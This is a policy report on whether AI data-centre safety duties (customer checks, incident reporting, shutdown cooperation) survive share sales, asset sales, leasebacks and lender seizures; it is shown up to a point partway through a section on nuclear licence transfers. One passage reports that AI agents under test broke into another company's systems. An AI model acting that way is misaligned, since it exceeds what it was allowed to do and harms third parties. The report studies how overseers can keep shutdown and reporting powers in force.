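# Keeping safety duties in force when AI data centres are sold

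## AI data centres, their safety duties and how they change hands

An AI data centre is a building or campus that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to chips designed to train and run AI models. These chips, called AI accelerators, do many simple calculations in parallel at high speed, and the most capable models need tens of thousands of them working together. A frontier compute facility is a data centre with enough advanced chips to train or run such models.

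AI data centres are expensive, hard to hide and fairly few, which makes them an attractive means of overseeing AI. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that the companies running them verify their customers' identities, report dangerous incidents and help shut down workloads when the law requires it. Over the same period, investors have begun to buy and sell the facilities. Funds buy them with borrowed money, put the building, the chips and the operating business into separate companies, and often sell some or all of those companies within years. After such a deal, a company may still owe a safety duty but no longer control the equipment it needs to perform it, and whoever controls that equipment may have no such duty.

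### The companies behind one facility

A landowner may own the site and lease it long-term to the company that owns the building. The operator runs the facility day to day. Its staff keep the power and cooling going, control who enters the halls and can switch equipment off. The chips may belong to the operator, to the tenant or to a financing company that leases them out. A cloud provider rents computing time to customers over the network, and holds the accounts, the billing records and the software controls that grant or block customers' access. An AI developer uses the chips to train or serve its models, either as a cloud provider's customer or as the tenant of a whole building. The financing comes from lenders, who have claims over the building, the chips or the shares, and often from an infrastructure fund, which pools investors' money to buy long-lived assets.

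One company can fill most of these roles at once, as the largest technology companies have often done, but even they are now starting to separate them. In October 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon was in talks to move about $8 billion of Nvidia hardware into a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets in one deal. The vehicle would borrow, sell a 10% equity stake to outside investors and lease the hardware back to Amazon, which would go on using it in five data centres. At an estimated $60,000 to $70,000 for each unit of two graphics processors and a central processor, the plan covers about 114,000 to 133,000 units. Deutscher notes that vehicles like this often have no employees. A company without employees cannot check a customer's identity or respond when a regulator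 wants a machine stopped, so a law that put safety duties on whoever owns the chips could assign them to a company that cannot carry them out.

Even the operator can be hard to identify. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. It looks at operators because a government can regulate a company based in its territory even when the data centre is abroad. The paper found no operator for 53% of the projects, which represent 36% of the investment. The sample includes projects that were still plans, and the data stop in 2024, so the figure mainly reflects gaps in the public record. A regulator with powers to demand documents might learn more. The paper also counts a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided the cloud service. That is sensible for many purposes, but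 the two roles come with different controls. The company running the site can cut the power to a hall, while the cloud provider can close one customer's account without affecting the others.

### Three duties

Customer verification means checking who rents computing power, who owns that customer and what the customer uses the power for. It is modelled on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their clients. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme for compute providers, meaning entities that give access to computing power. The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, the individuals who control the company or hold at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the work is for and, where relevant, look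 into anyone the customer sublets to. It would then monitor the account, since a customer may start small and grow, or may say that it is running a finished model while its usage looks like training. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which Egan and Heim wanted to set high enough to cover only a handful of models.

Incident reporting means telling an authority about a security breach or a dangerous AI event within a set time. The quality of a report depends on the records behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Such tracing requires logs, and a company that has just bought a data centre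 may not have received the seller's logs.

Shutdown cooperation means being able and obliged to cut a customer's computing power on a lawful order. Perez, a law professor, thinks the popular image of a kill switch is misleading because stopping a system is an institutional practice. Somebody needs the authority to order the stop, the decision needs a standard of evidence, and the system needs a point at which somebody can interrupt it. A targeted stop also depends on identifying the people it applies to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A data centre operator could face the same difficulty with its customers. If it does not know which customer is using which machines, it can obey a shutdown order only by switching off more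 than the order covers.

Few laws deal with stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The bill had not become law by late November, but its sponsor hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

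### Why put them on a data centre

US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim proposed keeping this renting legal and monitoring it, because renting gives a government more control than selling does. A provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip or govern what its new owner does with it. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many calculations a customer has run without looking at the customer's code or data.

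A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the proposal to four roles for compute providers. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify customers and some of their activities, and enforce rules by limiting or refusing access. The duties to verify customers and cooperate with shutdowns come directly from the verifying and enforcing roles. The duty to report incidents is more loosely connected to the four roles. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government as related but distinct, and they value record keeping partly because it lets investigators work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

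By their assessment, cutting off an account is highly feasible and already common practice. Checking identities is likely feasible for large customers, and so is telling a big training run from other work. But a provider cannot see which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do. The case for using the data centre is therefore strong for naming a customer or cutting one off, but much weaker for judging whether a workload is dangerous. Someone else will usually have to make that judgement and send the order to the provider.

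The most common objection is evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer whom one provider refuses can split the work across several providers or countries. This resembles *structuring* in banking, where a large transaction is broken into pieces that each fall below the reporting limit. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, though they concede that US antitrust law may be an obstacle. Another weakness arises when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. Both then gain from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

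The banking precedent also shows that companies may ignore duties that nobody enforces. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Computing has not yet reached the stage of enforcement. The customer checks that Heim and colleagues used as their case study rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

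The most important part of their paper for sales may be a footnote, which explains that they mean the entities that "own and operate" data centres and care more about the legal entity than the physical site. This definition suits a company that holds the building, the chips and the customer accounts together. When different companies hold them, the phrase describes either several entities or none. They also suggest that governments might license compute providers as they license operators of other critical infrastructure, and one of their examples is Ofwat, which regulates the water companies of England and Wales. A licence at least gives a regulator an identifiable party to contact when the owner changes.

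### What a sale moves

In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company itself, which keeps its contracts, licences, staff and liabilities under a new owner. The largest recent example is Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company with 51 campuses, according to Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition*. In July 2026, funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors completed the sale of all its equity to a consortium of the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including debt. The chief executive, management team and head office all stayed, according to w.media's *AIP-led consortium completes US$ 40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). Aligned's legal obligations also stayed the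 same, but new people can now decide whether to fund work such as customer verification, which costs money and occasionally loses a customer.

In an asset sale, by contrast, the buyer chooses what to buy, such as a building, a set of chips or a contract with a tenant. It takes on only the obligations that the law or the sale agreement passes to it, and the selling company keeps the rest. If a regulator had imposed a duty on the seller as a company, the duty would stay with the seller unless a rule transferred it with the building. The seller would then have a duty it could no longer carry out. Customer files, incident logs and the procedures for isolating one customer's machines are also assets, and the buyer gets them only if someone remembers to include them in the sale.

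A sale and leaseback separates a building's ownership from its use. On 16 November 2026, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC), a listed property trust managed by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to buy 75% of two joint ventures with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The ventures will own 13 new buildings. AWS will lease all of them back for an initial 12 years, or up to 32 with extensions. *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes the buildings as powered shells, which are structures with a power connection that the tenant fits out. The lease is "triple net", so AWS also pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep. A Chinese report, *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (金融界, 2026), puts the buildings' IT capacity at 647 megawatts and the annual rent increase at 2.75%, and describes the deal as buying the shell and not the chips. The parties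 expected to close before the end of the year.

Blackstone's trust gets most of the ownership and most of the rent. A duty that bound AWS as operator would continue, but one that bound the owner of the building would pass to a landlord that does not operate the machines. The deal has the effect of a sale and leaseback, but the trust is buying a stake in two companies that own buildings, so a rule that applied only to "sales of data centres" might not cover it.

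Stakes in a data centre can change hands higher up the ownership chain without any change on the site. In July 2026 Yondr, a data centre company, agreed to sell a majority stake in a campus of two working buildings in Slough, west of London, to GLIL Infrastructure, which invests for pension funds. Yondr will keep a minority stake and still run the campus for the same customer, as w.media's *Yondr Group to sell majority interest in UK data center asset* (2026) reports, so the customer may not notice the change. But a majority owner normally has more say over spending and any later sale, and perhaps over who runs the site, depending on the management contract. If a holding company owns the campus company and a fund owns the holding company, control can shift several steps away from anyone a data centre regulator has met.

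A data centre can also change hands unplanned, when a lender seizes it. The lender's rights depend on what the borrower pledged. Taking the operating company's shares works much like a share sale, because the company continues under new control. Taking the building resembles an asset sale. Chips are harder to handle, because a lender who takes them can move them to another site, perhaps in another country, and leave the operator with a duty to supervise machines it no longer has. Foreclosure law determines how quickly a lender can do any of this.

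### Why funds borrow and resell

The AWS deal shows how borrowing can raise the owners' return. The whole portfolio is valued at $5 billion, and its first-year net income is 7% of that, or about $350 million. A buyer who paid entirely in cash would earn 7%. The venture will instead borrow half the purchase price, as Blackstone's Nick Pell told Rojas (2026) in *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*. If the loan costs 5.5% a year (an assumed rate), interest comes to $137.5 million. That leaves $212.5 million for owners who have put in $2.5 billion, a return of 8.5%. If the owners borrowed 80% at the same rate, they would earn 13%.

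Debt magnifies losses in the same way. If the buildings lost a tenth of their value, owners who had borrowed half the price would lose a fifth of their own money, and those who had borrowed 80% would lose half. Debt also lets investors buy more with the same capital. *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) estimates that Blackstone's trust needs only $1.9 billion of cash for its share, and AIP hopes to turn $30 billion of equity into as much as $100 billion of investment. Lenders accept this because the income looks safe. AWS guarantees the rent on its 13 buildings, and Blackstone's trust has said that the largest cloud companies have historically renewed more than 90% of their data centre leases. CoStar's *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom* quotes that figure alongside the trust's own warning that it will depend on a small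 group of tenants.

Funds resell data centres partly because many funds have a fixed life, often around ten years, and must return their investors' money before it ends. They also make their gains early. Finding land, securing a power connection, building and signing a tenant are the risky steps, and cautious buyers will pay more for a data centre once it is full and earning rent, which the trade calls "stabilised". Yondr's chief executive, Aaron Wangenheim, explained the Slough sale as a way to "realise value from a high-quality, stabilised asset". Blackstone has been on both sides of this market in 2026, selling in the summer and buying through its new trust in November. In the summer deal, its funds agreed to sell their share of three fully leased data centres in Northern Virginia to the data centre company Digital Realty. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on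 Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026), that share averaged 64% of a portfolio worth $7.8 billion, and the funds took $1.2 billion in cash and $2.3 billion in Digital Realty stock for it.

Some buyers do intend to own data centres for the long term. A listed trust has no date by which it must sell everything, and pension investors such as those in GLIL want decades of steady income. The evidence on whether heavy debt and short ownership lead companies to skimp on safety comes from other industries.

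### A hypothetical facility

In an invented example with round numbers, a frontier compute facility has 100 megawatts of power and about 50,000 AI chips, which allows two kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. An infrastructure fund owns both the building and the operator. A separate company owns the chips and has pledged them to its lenders. The only tenant is an AI developer.

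| Party | What it holds | What it could do about the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | The building and the operator's shares | Set the operator's budget, appoint its directors, sell either or both |
| Operator | The site, its staff and the power controls | Record who enters, report what it sees, cut power to some or all of the chips |
| Chip company | Title to the chips and the lease to the developer | End the lease if its terms allow; it may have no staff |
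| Lenders | A claim on the chips | Little, until the chip company defaults |
| AI developer | The models, the software and its own users' accounts | Identify users, detect incidents, stop a workload cleanly |

The facility is large enough for a training run of the size that the 2023 executive order required developers to report. The order set that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at realistic efficiency, would take 90 days to perform that many. At the same rate, 50,000 would take about 108 days, and newer chips would take less time.

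The chips are also worth enough for lenders to want them. If each pair comes in a unit like Amazon's, the 50,000 would cost between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion. The building is harder to price. It would be worth around $0.8 billion at the AWS shells' value per megawatt, and about $2.7 billion at that of the leased Virginia buildings. The difference presumably reflects location and who paid for the fit-out. Either way, a large part of the facility's value is in chips that could be taken away by lorry.

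It is unclear which of these companies is the compute provider. Egan and Heim describe one as an entity that provides access to computing power, which could be the chip company, the operator or both. Heim and colleagues refer to entities that own and operate data centres, which fits the fund and its operator together but leaves out the company that owns the chips. Everybody knows who the single tenant is, so the harder part of customer verification is finding out whom the developer lets in, by subletting spare capacity or by selling access to its models. The operator cannot see this unless its contract allows it to. If the lenders took the chips and leased them to somebody else, the operator would be supplying power to a customer it had never checked.

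## Whom a duty binds: the company, the site or the chips

A law that creates a safety duty has to identify who must perform it. Some laws apply to a type of company, such as an AI developer. Others apply to whoever runs a certain kind of site, and US export controls apply to whoever handles a certain kind of chip. This choice largely determines how a sale affects the duty, although the drafters were probably not thinking about sales.

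### Duties on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds "frontier developers", which it defines as persons who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must all report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

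Neither act puts these duties on a data centre or its operator. If a developer sells its data centre and rents it back, the developer keeps all its duties and the buyer acquires none. In the hypothetical facility, only the tenant would have anything to report. A property deal therefore cannot remove these duties, but they don't cover the people best placed to notice some incidents. The guards and technicians who discover a break-in work for the operator, and under these acts only a contract would oblige the operator to tell the developer. SB 53 also treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model from the data centre and nobody was hurt as a result, neither company would have to report it under that part of the act.

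A sale of the developer or its models matters more. A share sale leaves the developer's duties in place and can add to them, because the new parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The effect of an asset sale is less certain. A company that buys a finished model has not trained it, so it may not be a frontier developer under the wording of SB 53. New York's legislature covered this case in the version of RAISE it passed in June 2025, before later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Under that version, anyone who acquired the full intellectual property rights in a model counted as its developer from then on and took over the duties. A law on data centres could include a similar rule in about one sentence.

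California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have bound data centre operators as well, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as a set of closely networked machines that can train AI and perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, keep those records for seven years, and judge whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would also have had to be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using. The third duty, reporting incidents, would have fallen on developers.

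SB 1047 would have worked well in an asset sale because it placed its duties on whoever operated the cluster. A buyer would have had those duties from the day it began operating the cluster, whatever the sale agreement said. The bill had practical weaknesses, though. It did not require a seller to pass on its customer files, and "operates" is hard to apply to a facility where one company controls the power and another controls the software. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly to a test based on the size and cost of models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no duties for cluster operators.

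### Duties that stay with the site

Texas has a shutdown power that depends very little on who owns a data centre. SB 6, in force since June 2025, covers customers that take 75 megawatts or more at a single site, which would include the hypothetical facility. Before connecting such a customer to the grid after 2025, the utility must have the equipment and procedures to cut the customer's supply when the grid operator orders emergency outages. The equipment is part of the grid connection, so it stays in place when the site is sold, and the utility can use it without the new owner's cooperation.

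But the Texas power is a poor substitute for shutdown cooperation. It exists to prevent blackouts, and what a customer is running is not grounds for using it. It works on the site's electricity supply, so officials cannot use it to single out one customer. Cutting the grid supply may also leave the chips running, because large data centres usually have backup generators, which SB 6 lets the grid operator call on in an emergency.

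The European Union's NIS2 directive requires "data centre service providers" of medium size or larger to report significant incidents. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many were late in writing it into national law. After a significant incident, a provider has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month after that notification to send a final report. Under a 2024 EU regulation, significant incidents include an intruder gaining physical access to the data centre. A provider in Europe would therefore have to report the break-in that SB 53 might miss, but the report would go to a cybersecurity authority, which may have little interest in what the stolen model can do.

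NIS2 binds companies according to what they run, so the buyer in an asset sale becomes the provider and takes on the reporting duty without anybody transferring it. However, a sale could end the duty if an AI developer bought the building it had been renting and ran it only for itself. The directive's preamble excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so the site would no longer provide a data centre service. The developer would then have to report only if it came under NIS2 for some other reason, for example as a cloud provider.

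The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, introduced in November 2025 and still before Parliament in early 2026, avoids this result for large sites. As introduced, it covers data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the company runs the site only for itself. A 100-megawatt facility would still be covered whether its new owner rented it out or used it only for itself. The bill sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2. It also extends existing British rules that treat a company as designated as soon as it meets the threshold, so the duty would bind the buyer without a decision from the regulator.

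### The US rule on remote access to chips

Export controls apply to an item wherever it goes. An advanced American chip remains subject to US law in a Malaysian data centre, and the law binds later holders as well as the company that first exported it. For years, however, the controls did not cover renting out a chip's computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside the regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

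A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes part of this exemption. Its central provision is 15 CFR 744.24, part of the export regulations. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI, following an executive order. The rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but the government can revise it after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

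The rule now requires a licence when somebody exports advanced chips, sends them between foreign countries or transfers them within one, knowing that they will go into a data centre serving companies based in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group is the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), installing an American chip in a foreign-made server does not take it outside the rule. Many other American components are exempt from export controls when they make up only a small share of a foreign product.

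The rule also covers a customer based outside the restricted countries if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in one of them. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* illustrated a similar test in an earlier rule with Volvo, a Swedish carmaker mostly owned by China's Geely. The test has applied to exports of the chips themselves since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. Under the new rule it also applies to renting, and data centres are expected to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, as part of customer verification. Operators have to repeat the check from time to time, since a Chinese group may buy a previously unrestricted customer.

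The rule leaves out small users. Its threshold is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP for each chip

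12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. If the hypothetical facility's 50,000 chips were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 66 times the threshold, and renting about 1.5% of them to a Chinese company would be enough to reach it. Running nonstop at peak 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and real training runs are well below peak speed. The rule therefore covers customers with too little computing power to train a frontier model in any useful time.

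The two law firms summarise the way computing power is counted differently. Wiley's alert refers to power for "an entity" from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refer to power for "companies". An operator with several small Chinese customers would be wise to add their computing power together. Morrison Foerster also call the threshold and the counting method key issues for industry comments, so the number could change.

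Spreading a customer's work over several buildings does not avoid the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A customer could still stay under the threshold by renting 500 H100s from each of two unconnected providers. Buying a data centre can also trigger the rule. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at one site, then buys a second site where the same company rents 400. If the operator links the two sites, the total rises to 900 chips and passes the threshold, although the customer has rented no extra chips.

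### Later changes of use

A data centre could import chips to serve local banks and begin renting them to a Chinese company two years later. Above the threshold, that change of use needs its own licence, even if the original exporter did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies whether or not the company now holding the chips took part in the original export. This is the rule's most useful feature when a data centre is sold, because a buyer cannot defend itself by arguing that only the first importer made promises about the chips.

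The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" as the party who must then seek the licence. This wording covers most of the companies behind one facility, but it does not settle which of them should apply. In the hypothetical facility, the fund, the chip company and the operator could each assume that one of the others will apply. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding facts as knowing them. Still, the rule would work better if it put the duty on one party and required the rest to cooperate.

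Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every few years, and it would pass to a buyer of the company's shares. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

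### What a change of owner does to the chips

Whether a sale by itself needs a licence depends on what counts as a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country, and does not mention ownership. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. Under these definitions, a change of owner alone is not a transfer. The November rule also amended other provisions in the same part of the regulations, so a buyer's lawyers would need to check the current wording.

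In a share sale, the same company keeps using the same chips for the same customers, so there is no transfer in the sense of a change of end user. The user also stays the same if a financing vehicle buys the chips and leases them back, as Amazon planned for its Nvidia hardware. In an asset sale, a new company takes over the chips and uses them, which makes the sale a transfer even if the chips stay where they are. That transfer needs a licence if the parties know that the data centre will serve restricted customers above the threshold.

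In some countries, an asset sale can require a licence regardless of who the customers are. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from this requirement if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

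A sale can end this exclusion. Suppose an American company owns the operator of a data centre in Malaysia and sells its shares in the operator to a Canadian pension fund. The chips already in the building have not moved or changed users, so the sale should not need a licence under the definition above. But the operator no longer has an American ultimate parent, so it needs a licence for every new shipment, including replacements for worn-out chips. If the fund instead bought the chips and put them into a new company of its own, that company would be a new end user and the sale itself would need a licence. An American buyer could use the exclusion in either case.

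It can be hard to tell whether a buyer has an American parent. The consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers includes BlackRock's infrastructure business, which is American, and MGX, which is from Abu Dhabi. If no single member controls the company, a test based on a single ultimate parent may give no clear answer. The same problem arises with a fund managed from New York that gets most of its money from abroad.

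If a Chinese buyer acquired an overseas operator, BIS would require a licence for any new chips exported to it. The position is less clear for chips the operator already has, because a share sale leaves the end user unchanged. It would become clearer if the operator began supplying its new parent with computing power above the threshold, since that would be a change of use. A government that wanted to block the purchase itself would need a power to approve buyers.

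An export violation can also create liability for later buyers and lenders. Under a long-standing provision, General Prohibition Ten, nobody may knowingly buy, finance, use or service an item that was exported in breach of the rules. A buyer or lender who learns of an old violation could therefore break the law by keeping the machines running. In its May guidance, BIS told bona fide data centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing chips because of that guidance, "until further notice". But the November rule contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful. Anyone buying a data centre that has served such customers will want to know whether its chips were deployed lawfully.

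A licence does not transfer with the chips. An exporter can generally pass its licence to another company only with the bureau's written approval. A buyer may therefore acquire the chips and the need for a licence without getting the seller's licence.

The rule reaches widely but does little for AI safety in general. It does not cover a data centre in Texas, because using or selling a chip within the United States is not an export. It also does not cover French or Indian customers, however dangerous their projects. Operators must find out who owns their customers, but the rule does not require them to report a dangerous AI event or keep the ability to stop a workload. BIS could perhaps add such conditions to individual licences, though only data centres that need a licence would have to meet them.

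### Conditions, approvals and registries

Export licences can already carry conditions that resemble the three duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to refuse applications to export certain chips to China, but since its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in January 2026 it has decided them case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). One condition is that exporters make recipients screen their own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. The licences also restrict resale and require records of downstream users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), which questions whether the government can enforce these conditions.

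A restriction on resale prevents safety duties from lapsing in an asset sale, because the seller cannot lawfully make the sale on its own authority. It has less effect on a share sale, because the same company still holds the chips.

Other controls depend on approving particular companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates but limited access to advanced chips to approved entities. Such an approval gives the government a named company to deal with, and it does not pass automatically to a buyer of the chips. The weak point is again a share sale, because the approved company remains the same while control of it changes hands. The approval would have to lapse, or at least come up for review, when that happens.

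A chip registry would record the owner, location and user of each advanced chip, much as a vehicle registry does for cars. If every sale required a new entry, a regulator could find the current holder without tracing a series of private contracts. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule contained a partial version, which required certain approved companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and counted a company's computing power together with that of its parents and subsidiaries. CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations, still showed the text in August 2026. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

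Location verification would check such records against the chips' physical locations. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down. The method could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another country after a sale or a default. It cannot detect a sale that leaves the chip in place, as every share sale does, so a registry would still be needed.

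The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, combines the two ideas. As introduced, it would require exported advanced chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. The bill concerns smuggling and, like the remote-access rule, would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

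### Where a duty survives

No jurisdiction appears to license frontier compute facilities for all three duties. The United States came closest to approving individual facilities with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which created a special authorisation for data centres abroad. This allowed them to receive exported chips, but they did not need it to operate. China already requires commercial data centres to hold a telecoms licence, and its Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to check many users' identities, report security incidents and stop the spread of unlawful content. These rules roughly cover the subjects of all three duties, but they apply to internet services in general, and blocking content is different from stopping a training run.

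The table shows how the three approaches apply to the main kinds of sale. The middle column is based on a law that binds whoever runs the site, as SB 1047 would have. The last column is for chips that are abroad and subject to US export controls.

| Sale | Duty on a named company or AI developer | Duty on whoever runs the site | Duty on whoever holds the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company that holds the duty | Survives, under new control | Survives, under new control | Survives; new shipments may need a licence if the parent is no longer American |
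| The whole facility, as assets | Stays with the seller, which may be unable to perform it | Starts afresh for the buyer | Binds the buyer; the sale may itself need a licence |
| The building, leased back | Survives | Survives, because the operator is the same | Survives |
| The chips, leased back | Survives, if the lease preserves access and control | Survives, on the same condition | Survives; probably no transfer while the user is the same |
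| The chips, moved to another site | Stays with the seller, which has lost the chips | Ends for those chips at the old site; the new site's law applies | Follows the chips; a move to another country may need a licence |

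## Government consent before a sale

A duty that binds a company survives the sale of its shares, but the new owner can cut the budget for performing it. A regulator that learns of the sale afterwards has to wait for a breach, prove it and impose a penalty, and by then the seller has been paid and is no longer involved. If the company holds a licence that cannot pass to a new owner without government consent, the sale cannot lawfully close until the regulator agrees. This gives both buyer and seller a strong reason to accept conditions they would otherwise resist.

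The United States has required government consent before the sale of a nuclear reactor since 1954. Similar rules apply to American telecoms licences and British banks, and many governments review purchases for national security. Some of these reviews could already apply to the sale of a frontier compute facility, although none was designed with AI safety duties in mind.

### Nuclear licences

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the transfer of a reactor licence, "directly or indirectly", without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator. The ban covers any transfer of control, so a sale several levels up the ownership chain needs consent even if the company named on the licence stays the same. It also covers involuntary transfers, such as those in bankruptcy. The NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* gives two less obvious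 examples: putting a new holding company above the licence holder, and selling the stake of a minority owner that does not run the plant. Under a similar rule for data centres, Yondr would have needed consent to sell the majority of its Slough campus, even though it continued to run the site.

The buyer must prove that it is fit to hold the licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* (10 CFR 50.80), which applies section 184, requires it to supply the same information about its identity, technical skill and finances as a first-time applicant. It must also explain the purpose of the transfer and the deal that prompted it. In an indirect transfer, the licence holder stays the same but gets a new owner, so the NRC considers whether that owner would make the holder less qualified.

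Most of the review concerns money, because the plant's staff and procedures usually stay the same. An owner that sells its power on the open market must estimate its operating costs for each of the next five years and identify the funds that will cover them. It must also show that it can pay to dismantle the plant.

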